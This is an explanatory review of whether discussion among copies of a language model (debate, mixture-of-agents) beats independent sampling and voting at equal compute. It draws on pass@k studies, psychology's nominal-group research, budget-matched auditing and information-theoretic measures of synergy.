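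Real benchmarks often contain enough questions on the favourable side. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi summarises results for 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Single runs averaged 67.0% and votes among five runs 74.7%. The instances exchanged nothing, so anyone who credits a gain to discussion has to show that it goes beyond what a vote achieves. (Votes can also settle the individual steps of a long task, as in a system called MAKER.)

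The gains usually stop early, though. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried selecting answers by voting, best-of-n with a reward model, and votes weighted by the reward model's scores. Over that range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 samples, the methods missed an available right answer on more than half of the problems. Voting can't find a rare right answer because it favors common answers. The reward model could have found some of the rare ones but mostly didn't.

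Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to easier, school-level problems and found over 90% of them sound. Correct attempts may therefore contain reasoning that a better selector could in principle use to recognise them, even when only one attempt is correct.

### Mistakes that all the copies make

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent votes. Copies that receive the same prompt and exchange nothing make their random draws independently, but they tend to fail on the same problems. If we pick one of the hundred problems at random, a single attempt fails with probability 0.6. Two attempts both fail 53% of the time, compared with 36% if their failures were unrelated, because a first failure makes it more likely that the problem is one of the hard ones.

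Anchan and Sen use a simple case to show what this does to large groups. Suppose each copy fails with probability ε. With probability ρ, some feature of the problem makes all copies succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent. The chance that all *N* copies fail is then

$$\rho\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\varepsilon^N$$

As *N* grows, the second term approaches zero and the first doesn't change. If each copy fails 40% of the time and ρ is 0.3, all five copies fail together 12.7% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. A million copies still all fail together 12% of the time. Voting has the same 12% minimum failure rate in this case, so adding votes can't raise accuracy above 88%. Five votes are right 65.8% of the time, compared with 68.3% if they were independent.

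The floor on unsolved problems depends on the selector as well as the copies. In the hundred-problem example, with enough copies, a perfect selector leaves 20 problems unsolved and a strict majority vote leaves 60. The difference comes from the 40 hard problems, where the copies are usually wrong, so the vote fails, but are occasionally right, and a perfect selector needs only one correct answer.

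Extra samples from the same prompt can't lower the floor, but a harness can try to make the copies less alike. Brown and colleagues relied on random sampling alone, but suggest adding higher-level variation, as in AlphaCode, a programming system that attached different descriptive tags to different samples. The same computation could instead be used to let one instance think for longer. Anchan and Sen show that, in their model, a large enough group of parallel attempts beats one longer attempt if the group's floor is lower than the error rate at which longer thinking stops helping. Which is lower will vary from task to task.

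### Does a large *k* show what a model already contains?

Some researchers use pass@k to test whether further training adds abilities to a model's weights or only makes the model use existing ones more often. The test assumes that one success in hundreds of attempts shows that a model could already solve a problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way of training models to reason. In this method, the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text that led to right answers more likely.

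Yue and colleagues used mathematics, programming and image-based problems to compare models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models (the *base models*) caught up and then overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. During one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

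The hundred problems can show how such a crossover happens. Suppose training raises the success rate on 30 of the hard problems from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers it to zero on the other ten. The trained model now gets 51 right with one attempt, compared with 40 before. But it can never solve more than 70, while the base model can reach 80, and the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. Yue and colleagues saw a similar shift on one benchmark, where training made success rates near 1 more common and low ones rarer, but also left more problems with a rate of zero.

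They conclude that current training of this kind makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The trained model's solutions were also likely outputs of the base model, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on text from a stronger model, raised pass@k at every *k*.

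If they are right, selecting among answers from many copies of the base model can improve results more than this training does. Yue and colleagues compared a single attempt by a trained model with 256 attempts by its base model, using a perfect selector to choose among the 256. The base model scored more than 40 percentage points higher for all six training algorithms they tried.

Critics object that some of the base model's successes may be lucky guesses. This matters in mathematics because the checker tests only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning from the base model for 24 of 25 school-level problems,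 but their AIME check covered only six clear cases, of which five passed.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) tests the objection on a larger scale with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On five mathematics benchmarks, comparing a base model with its trained version gave a different result under this measure than under ordinary pass@k, and a manual inspection found that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Another language model graded the reasoning and can make mistakes, although the paper reports results under three rules for combining repeated gradings. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where the guessing objection has little force because passing a full set of tests by luck is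 nearly impossible.

Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large *k*. They leave open whether much larger training runs would change this. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

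Part of the disagreement is about how large *k* may be. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof, so success at an astronomically large *k* can't show that a model has any ability. They rely on values up to about 1,000, which are practical to run. But suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 25% of the time. A whole attempt then succeeds about once in a million, and 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 80%, about one attempt in nine succeeds. The training only made ten familiar steps more reliable, but it would seem to have added a new ability if the models were compared at *k* = 1,024, and to have made an existing one more frequent if they were compared at *k* = 10 million.

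## How can an effect of interaction be told apart from extra samples and extra compute?

When instances that read one another's work beat a single instance, the gain may come from the extra calls rather than the reading. Psychologists studying human groups had the same problem long before language models existed, because four people usually produce more than one person does, whether or not talking helps them.

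### Nominal groups

In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this a year later by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, some in groups of four and others alone. They then merged the lists of four people who had worked alone, counting each idea once. Psychologists call four people combined this way a *nominal group*, and their merged list shows what four people would produce if talking neither helped nor hindered them. The nominal groups came up with nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones.

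*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. The evidence on quality is weaker, because although nominal groups scored higher in all six studies that added up quality ratings, that sum depends heavily on the number of ideas, and other measures of quality showed no consistent pattern. In their own experiments, Diehl and Stroebe traced most of the loss to the limit of one speaker at a time. Copies of a model can all write at once, so they may avoid this loss, but the nominal group is just as useful a baseline for them.

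For copies of a model, a nominal group is a set of independent attempts pooled by a fixed rule, which is the selection route. In brainstorming, pooling only removes duplicates, but when questions have one right answer, the score depends on the rule. Psychologists often use "truth wins", which counts a group as right if any member is right, as in pass@k with a perfect selector. On the hundred problems from earlier, five attempts average 56.4 right answers under truth wins and 40 under a strict majority vote. If five copies scored 50 after a discussion, that would look like a loss of about six against truth wins or a gain of ten against the majority vote. A fair comparison uses the same selector for the discussion and the nominal group.

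### Beating the best member

Other studies compare a group with its own members. The psychologist James Larson calls it *weak synergy* when interaction lifts a group above its average member, and *strong synergy* when it lifts the group above its best one. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) measured both in 48 groups of about three students. Each student imagined surviving a plane crash in northern Canada and ranked 12 items by their importance for survival, and then the groups did the same. The researchers scored each ranking by its closeness to an expert's. On average, the groups scored 0.2 points below their average member and 5.5 points below their best. The researchers tried four sets of instructions for how groups should decide, and under all four the average group did worse than its best member.

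Collins and Guetzkow named such a gain the *assembly bonus effect* in 1964. Propp's *In Search of the Assembly Bonus Effect* explains the idea that good interaction lets members combine their knowledge into something better than the sum of their separate efforts. Critics held that a group can at best equal that sum.

In a study by Michaelsen, Watson and Black (1989), students took course tests alone and then immediately retook them in groups, with both scores counting towards their grades. Of the 222 groups, 215 outscored their best member. Tindale and Larson (1992), in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?*, argued in reply that groups had to be compared with their members question by question, not by total score.

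An invented test with six true-or-false questions shows why:

| Question | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A group that follows the majority gets five questions right, one more than its best member, which is strong synergy by the usual definition. But the three could have got the same score by handing in their answers without speaking, and the group got no question right that all three had missed individually. It also lost question 6, which Ben had right. Under truth wins, where the group gets a question right if any member does, it would have scored six. When Tindale and Larson analyzed the real tests this way, the groups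 never reached the truth-wins score.

A right answer that no copy gave before the discussion would be better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. Take the 40 hard problems among the hundred, on which a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. Five copies all fail on about 24 of them. The five might then talk and solve two or three of those, but one more independent attempt at each of the 24 would have solved about as many.

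### Why the best copy is a poor yardstick

Identical copies with the same prompt all have the same expected score, so the one that scores highest is only the luckiest. A single run on the hundred problems averages 40, but by luck alone the best of five will score about 43 and the best of a hundred about 47. In a human group, the best member may know more than the others and would probably come out ahead again on another test.

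This makes the comparison with the best copy arbitrary. A large collective has to beat a higher score than a small one, and a collective with a good selector easily beats the best copy without any interaction.

*Deep diversity and strong synergy* (Larson, 2007) also gives a reason to doubt that similar members gain much from cooperating. In its simulations, groups searched for the best solution to problems with too many options to check them all. Cooperating during the search helped groups whose members used different strategies and hurt groups whose members used the same one. Copies of a model may be closer to the second kind, though random sampling and different instructions can give them different strategies. The simulated problem solvers were also far simpler than language models, so the result would need to be tested on copies of a model.

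### Giving both sides the same budget

PACE, the auditing method described earlier, applies the idea of a nominal group to language models and adds an account of what each side spends. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tracks six resources:

- the tokens that a model writes while thinking, before its answer
- all tokens that it reads or writes
- money
- time
- the number of independent attempts
- calls to outside tools, such as test suites and search engines.

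No experiment can make all six resources equal at once, so researchers have to choose which ones to match before they see any results. Otherwise they could pick whichever resource makes their system look best. They also report the others, or say that they didn't measure them.

The method sorts baselines into four categories. Category A compares the collective with one attempt by a single instance at temperature zero. Category B compares it with several independent attempts, without checking that both sides use equal resources. Category C matches or caps at least one resource. Category D measures how the accuracy of independent instances rises as they use more resources, so researchers can compare them with the collective at about the same resource use. A category A comparison can't separate the effect of interaction from that of extra computation. In nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi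 audited, many gains over a single attempt disappeared when the baseline was repeated samples.

Suppose five copies discuss each of the hundred problems for two rounds. A perfect checker returns a right answer if any of the five final answers is right, and the collective solves 60 problems on average. That is 20 more than a single attempt. PACE splits such a gain in two:

$$p_{\text{collective}} - p_{\text{single}} = \underbrace{[\,p_{\text{collective}} - f(B)\,]}_{\text{coordination effect}} + \underbrace{[\,f(B) - p_{\text{single}}\,]}_{\text{compute effect}}$$

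Here *B* is the collective's budget, and *f*(*B*) is the best accuracy that instances could reach on that budget without reading one another's work. They may vote, use the same tools, think for longer or mix these methods. The equation always holds because *f*(*B*) cancels out, so it doesn't show what caused the gain.

Nobody knows *f*(*B*) exactly, because it covers every possible arrangement without communication. But the score of any such arrangement run within the budget is a lower bound on *f*(*B*), and therefore sets an upper limit on the coordination effect.

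### How many samples a discussion costs

To find a baseline of the right size, we have to convert a discussion into independent samples. Say that the prompt has *c* tokens and an answer has *ℓ*, so one sample costs *c* + *ℓ*. If *K* instances talk for *T* rounds, they make *KT* calls, which cost *KT*(*c* + *ℓ*) before anybody reads a message. In every round after the first, each instance also reads the latest answers of the other *K* − 1, which adds (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ* tokens in all. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

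$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. With five instances, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, this comes to 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 samples. If the prompt and the answer have 500 tokens each, for example, the ten calls cost 10,000 tokens and reading the 20 messages costs another 10,000.

A discussion with ten calls uses as much compute as 20 attempts, because the instances use half of the tokens for reading. A third round raises the figure to 35 attempts. Ten instances talking for two rounds use as much compute as 65 attempts, since the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Long discussions use even more if instances reread the whole conversation in each round.

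Twenty independent attempts with the same perfect checker solve 75.1 of the hundred problems on average, so *f*(*B*) in the example is at least 75.1%. The extra computation added at least 35 points to the score of a single attempt. The coordination effect is at most −15 points, which means the copies would have solved more problems by working independently.

That result depends on comparing the methods by token count. Suppose that tokens a model writes cost five times as much as tokens it reads. Talking involves a lot of reading, so the same money would buy only about 13 independent attempts. These would solve about 70 problems, still more than 60, but if the totals were closer, the choice of resource could change which method does better. Comparing by time would again favour the independent attempts, because they can all run at once, while a second round of talking has to wait for the first.

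### What a baseline can prove

A baseline that used less than the collective can't prove that talking helped, but it can prove that talking wasn't needed. For a baseline that used more, it is the other way round:

| | Collective scores higher | Collective scores the same or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline used at least as much of every matched resource | Gain over this baseline | Undecided, unless the budgets were equal |
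| Baseline used no more of any matched resource | Undecided, unless the budgets were equal | No coordination gain |

If the baseline used more of one resource but less of another (more samples but less compute, for example) than the interacting instances, the comparison can't show whether interaction had an effect. Sampling error can also make the result unclear.

The first-round answers of a discussion can serve as a baseline without interaction, because the instances write them before reading one another's answers. Pooling them requires no extra calls and always uses less computation than the full discussion. If the pool does as well as the final answers, the later rounds added nothing to the score. If the final answers are better, the extra computation alone may explain the gain. In the example, the first-round pool scores 56.4 and the full discussion 60, so this baseline can't show whether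 interaction helped, and the comparison with the 20 attempts settles the question.

Even a proven gain is only a gain over the baseline that was tested. A discussion that solved 78 of the hundred problems would beat 20 independent attempts that used the same total number of tokens, but a few instances that each generated longer reasoning might have solved 79.

Researchers can also mistake chance for a real gain if they try many team designs and report the best one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 designs that had no real advantage. Analyses that ignored the search led to false claims of a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for analyses that accounted for it.

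Even if a collective wins with equal samples and compute, that doesn't show that the content of its messages mattered. More text in the context or a second chance to answer might explain the gain. PACE includes a placebo test in which the harness replaces each message with an answer to a different problem, cut or repeated to match the original message's length. If the collective does equally well with these irrelevant messages, its gain didn't come from what the instances told one another. The test isn't perfect, because irrelevant text can also distract a model or happen to break up a wrong consensus.

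PACE also uses average accuracy, so Tindale and Larson's objection to total scores applies to it too. Suppose the 60 problems the discussion solved in the example were the 40 easy ones, 15 hard ones and five of the last 20. The 20 independent attempts solve more hard problems and have a much higher average accuracy, but they solve none of the last 20. The discussion's most interesting result, solving five problems that the independent attempts did not solve, would not show up in the average. To find it, researchers would have to compare results problem by problem and use many attempts on each one.

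### What two instances know only together

If every instance gets the same prompt and no outside feedback, messages between them can't add any information about the right answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this from a standard result in information theory. Everything in a message comes from the prompt and from random draws unrelated to the answer. Exchanging messages may still help, since models don't extract everything from a prompt on the first attempt, but that benefit comes from extra computation.

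Instances with different evidence need a separate analysis. *Partial information decomposition* describes how the information about an outcome is spread over several sources. It builds on *mutual information*, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), the amount by which knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss.

Two sources can hold four kinds of information about *Y*. Some may be available from either source (redundant), some only from the first or only from the second (unique), and some only from both together (synergistic). Then

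$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

while the first source alone provides Red + Un₁ and the second alone provides Red + Un₂.

The cleanest case of synergistic information is a rule called exclusive-or. Two instances each see one random bit, and the right answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same:

| First instance sees | Second instance sees | Right answer |
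|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An instance that sees only one source learns nothing about the answer, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the instance sees a 0 or a 1. Each source alone therefore provides zero bits, so the redundant and unique parts are all zero. Both sources together determine the answer, so they provide one bit, all of it synergistic.

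Until one instance shares its observation with the other, though, they can only guess and will be right half the time. The synergistic bit exists before they exchange anything. It shows that an exchange could help, but the instances still have to use that information. Riedl and Rosas propose synergistic information about an outcome as a requirement for calling a system's behaviour emergent. One can accept that requirement without treating such information as a sign of good performance.

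Synergistic information can also appear when copies don't communicate. Suppose two copies independently answer a two-way question, and each is right 80% of the time. One answer provides 0.28 bits about the truth, and both together provide 0.46. Neither copy is a better source, so common definitions treat the 0.28 bits as redundant and set the unique parts to zero. The remaining 0.18 bits count as synergistic. They arise because two agreeing answers are more trustworthy than one, which is an effect of the selection route.

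Interaction can also help without producing synergistic information between the outputs. If one instance writes half a proof and another reads it and completes it, the second instance's output contains the whole solution. An analysis that treats the two outputs as the sources will find no synergistic information, because the first output adds nothing to the second, even though there might have been no proof without the first.

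### Choosing a measure of redundancy

In the exclusive-or example, we could work out every part because some of the amounts were zero. Usually there are three equations for four unknowns, so the researcher has to define one part separately. A common choice is to set redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that the sources provide alone.

The common definition of redundancy can give strange results. Suppose the answer consists of two independent random digits, each 0 or 1, and each instance knows one of them. It seems natural to say that each instance has one bit of unique information, but this definition counts one bit as redundant because both instances provide one bit, even though the bits are different. That leaves no unique information, so the equation requires one bit of synergistic information. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that this definition may not suit every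 setting. Researchers have proposed others, but some of the requirements behind them contradict one another, so no single definition is best for all purposes. Anyone who claims that a collective has synergistic information should therefore state which definition they used and whether the result holds under others.

A full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources because the number of parts grows so quickly, and researchers often analyze pairs instead. But looking only at pairs can miss all the information the group has about the answer. Suppose three instances each see a random bit, and the answer is 1 when the number of ones is odd. The three bits together determine the answer, but any two of them give no information about it.

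### Ten agents guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of identical models playing a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

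Agents do worse in this game when they all behave identically. If a group of ten agents is 10 short of the target and each agent raises its guess by 10, the group overshoots by 90, and it can alternate between overshooting and undershooting for a long time. The group does better if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs. In preliminary runs with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, and a higher temperature raised the odds.

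In the main experiment, Riedl tested groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under three conditions, with 200 groups in each. In the first condition, the agents got only the rules. In the second, they also got a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, they got the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Personas made agents within a group behave more differently from one another, and the extra instruction increased the differences further. The guesses of three agents together reliably helped to predict the group's next error only when agents had that instruction. Even then, the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so the coordination seems to have come mainly from agents responding to the shared feedback in compatible ways. The three conditions also did not differ significantly in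 how often groups won.

Riedl found signs of synergistic information in all three conditions, using two different tests. The evidence is clearer for the groups taken together than for any single group. On one test, the combined result was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, which is no more than expected by chance.

Neither synergistic nor redundant information predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, and each kind increased the benefit of the other by about 27% on the scale of the statistical model. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs redundancy to stay aligned on the goal and synergy to have its members contribute different things. That fits the game well, because agents have to react differently to the same feedback. However, the finding is a correlation, and both kinds of information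 develop during the same rounds in which a group succeeds or fails. Riedl also tested whether the instruction to think about others raised success by increasing synergistic information. The estimated effect was small and just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.053).

Riedl's measurements have the same weaknesses as the method. He reduced each guess to "high" or "low" because the games were too short for anything finer. One test covered only pairs of agents and measured how well their current guesses predicted both of their next ones. Under the definitions of redundancy he used, two agents that each kept repeating their own guesses could show synergistic information, for the same reason as in the two-digit example. To guard against this, he compared the results with shuffled data that kept each agent's own pattern but broke the timing between agents. The other test can detect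 combinations of any size, but it subtracts shared information once for every agent that holds it, so a highly redundant group can score below zero even if it has synergistic information.

Of four other models, three (Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3) won about as often as GPT-4.1 and showed similar signs of synergy. The fourth, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

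The experiment had no single-agent baseline and didn't match budgets, and Riedl says he wasn't trying to show that a team beats a lone agent. A team probably wouldn't beat one in this game, because an agent that controlled the whole total could halve the range of possible numbers after every answer and reach the target in a few rounds.

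## Do instances that discuss the same problem beat instances that work apart?

Question-answering tests allow the comparison that Riedl's guessing game lacked, because copies that never communicate can answer the same questions and vote.

### Debate and mixture-of-agents

In a *debate*, several instances first answer a question separately. The harness then shows each instance all the responses and prompts it to answer again. After a fixed number of rounds, the instances vote. The harness doesn't assign them sides to defend. In a sparse debate, each instance reads only some of the other responses. In a centralised debate, a single instance reads all the responses and writes an updated one for the group.

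*Mixture-of-agents* arranges instances in layers. Instances in the first layer answer independently, and those in the next layer read these answers and write new ones. In a two-layer version, a single instance called the aggregator reads the first layer's answers and writes the final one. It may pick one answer or combine several.

A vote on the opening answers, before any instance has read another's, shows how well selection alone works. The debate adds only the difference in results between that vote and the final one.

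### Information and computation

As noted earlier, messages between instances with the same prompt can't add information about the right answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why with a thought experiment. Let *C* be everything a single instance has in its context, *M* the messages that a team would produce from *C*, and *Y* the right answer. The *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, gives

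$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Anyone who has *C* could write the same messages, apply whatever rule the team uses, and be right just as often. The best possible use of *C* is therefore at least as good as the best possible use of *M*.

Real models fall short of that. The prompt "37 × 48" contains all the information needed to work out the answer, but a model can still get it wrong, then get it right after seeing another copy's working. Drawing more samples or thinking for longer might help just as much. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, the theorem doesn't rank these ways of using computation, so only experiments can show which works best.

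Tran and Kiela also made the context harder to read by replacing some of its tokens with random ones. They then compared a single instance with a chain of instances that each handled one step of the question. The single instance did better when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the chain was clearly ahead at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences was less damaging, and the single instance kept its lead.

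### Debate as a head count

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) analyses debate with a model in which instances only count answers. Each instance's belief behaves like an urn of balls, and the instance answers by drawing one. If the urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, the instance has a 60% chance of being right. After each round, it adds a matching ball for every answer it has read, including its own.

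If five such instances debate, three of their answers will be right on average, so each urn will then hold an average of six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%. In a single debate, the belief can rise as high as 80% if all five answers are right or fall as low as 30% if all five are wrong, but over many debates these changes cancel out. This makes the belief a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value always equals its current one.

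Debate can even make the final vote less accurate. Before the debate, five instances that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. After one round in the urn model, this falls to 66.7%, although each instance is still right 60% of the time on average. All five have read the same answers, so when most of those answers are wrong, all five become more likely to be wrong.

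The proof assumes that each instance's belief equals the average belief of those it reads, which holds for identical copies that all read one another. It also assumes that a right answer carries no more weight than a wrong one. Real instances read arguments as well as conclusions, and one sound argument might outweigh three bad guesses. Still, Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual debaters stayed almost flat from round to round, as the mathematical model predicts.

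### Fourteen comparisons

Choi and colleagues tested two small models on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense among other things. Each debate had five copies of one model. These are the average percentages of right answers for debates in which every instance read all the others:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 72.1 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
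| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 | 69.1 |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 | 74.7 |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates from these data that a two-round debate scores about 4.5 points higher than a single run but about 3 points lower than the vote. The vote uses the debaters' opening answers, so debating took more computation and lowered the group's score. Longer debates scored even lower.

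Debate's loss was less consistent than the average suggests. Debate beat the vote in six of the 14 pairings of a model with a question set, and tied in one. Without Qwen on arithmetic, where the vote got 99% right and debate 76%, the average gap shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.6. Choi and colleagues also tried a larger Qwen model on two of the question sets, where the vote and the best debates scored practically the same.

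### The conformity threshold

Discussion changes the accuracy of individual instances if right and wrong ones are not equally easy to sway. Suppose that in each round a wrong instance becomes right with probability *a*, and a right one becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the instances is right, one round changes that share by (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the point at which gains and losses balance:

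$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. If 60% of instances start out right, one round corrects 12% of the group and misleads 6%, which raises accuracy to 66%. If 90% start out right, one round corrects 3% and misleads 9%, which lowers accuracy to 84%. Each round closes 40% of the gap to 75%, so a long debate ends up near 75% wherever it began. Discussion can therefore lower accuracy even when it is three times as likely to correct a wrong instance as to mislead a right one, because few instances were wrong to begin with.

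The threshold applies to the accuracy of individual instances. Discussion can raise that accuracy and still make a group's vote less accurate. If five independent instances are each right 60% of the time, their vote is right 68.3% of the time. After the round that lifts each of them to 66%, a second vote would be right 78% of the time if their answers were still independent. If the discussion had brought all five to the same answer, the vote would be right only 66% of the time, which is lower than the 68.3% they had before it.

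The formula also holds *a* and *b* fixed no matter how many instances are right. For the last 20 of the hundred problems, which no instance solves alone, it would predict that one round of discussion corrects 30% of the answers. That seems far too high when no instance has a right answer for the others to copy. An average over a whole test won't show whether *a* is above zero on such problems, so *a* has to be measured on them separately.

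### Making right answers more persuasive

Most replies to Choi and colleagues accept the mathematics and change the assumptions. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, describe a competing theory by Hu and colleagues. In that theory, debate can beat the vote if at least one instance starts with an answer that clearly fits the true solution better than any alternative, because the others then shift towards it. Both theories can be right, and which one applies depends on whether an instance can recognise a right answer that it didn't find. Recognising one seems plausible for a short proof but less so for an obscure date.

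Yoa and colleagues therefore have one instance answer alone first. It consults other instances, one at a time, only if the probabilities it gave to its own answer suggest that it is unsure. They report that this method is about as accurate as multi-agent methods and uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single instance.

Choi and colleagues also tried to protect right answers. In one variant, an instance keeps its answer if it agrees with the majority. In another, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B, these variants raised the accuracy of two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, just short of the 76.9% the plain vote scored. A third variant froze any answer that was right and reached as much as 83.6%, but it requires already knowing the answers, so it mostly shows how much a perfect selector would help.

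In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make two changes to debate. The harness draws ten answers and starts the debate with the five that differ most from one another. The researchers also train the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and to consider the other instances' ratings. They prove that if more confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises during the debate. Compared with a vote, the two changes together raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 33.5% to 36.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29.0% to 35.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a broad test of general knowledge, the gains were half a percentage point or less.

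These gains are hard to credit to discussion for two reasons. First, the diverse start drew twice as many samples, as the selection route does, and this raised the share of Qwen's debates containing a right answer from 79% to 91%. Second, the training changes the model's weights. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama only to pick the best answer from a diverse pool, without confidence scores, it reached 35.0% on GPQA, almost the same as with confidence scores.

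### Comparisons at equal cost

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit covers 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. On average, they scored 3.2 points below a single attempt and 4.2 points below baselines that used repeated samples or matched the multi-agent system on a resource. The multi-agent system did not beat such baselines in 74% of comparisons. Of 123 apparent wins over a single attempt, 53 disappeared when the comparison was with repeated samples instead, though most of those 53 were already within the noise.

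These averages don't estimate how often discussion helps in general, because six of the nine studies set out to test multi-agent systems sceptically, one of them supplied 180 of the configurations, and the collection includes designs other than debate. Where researchers explicitly matched a resource, the average deficit was only 1.2 points.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Five copies that debated for three rounds got 56.7% right and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote of 16 independent copies got 58.1% right with 13,982 tokens. The estimated effect of debating is −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5, so a modest benefit remains possible. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below votes that used the same number of tokens.

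The content of the messages seems to have mattered little, because the debaters still got 55.0% of the questions right when the harness replaced the messages with answers to other questions. The debate did lead the copies to agree, including on wrong answers. After debating, all five gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that never communicated.

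*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three-round debates among three small models with a vote over nine samples. Debate beat a single agent by 3 to 7 points on three tests, but it did not beat the vote. The debaters fixed more wrong answers than they introduced, mostly in the first exchange. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the debaters kept rereading one another's answers.

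Independent samples are not the only rival. Tran and Kiela gave a single instance the same limit on thinking tokens as a whole team, on questions that require linking several facts. In their version of debate, two instances answer, criticise each other, and hand over to an aggregator. The table shows the average percentage of right answers over four models and two question sets:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One instance | Debate |
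|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

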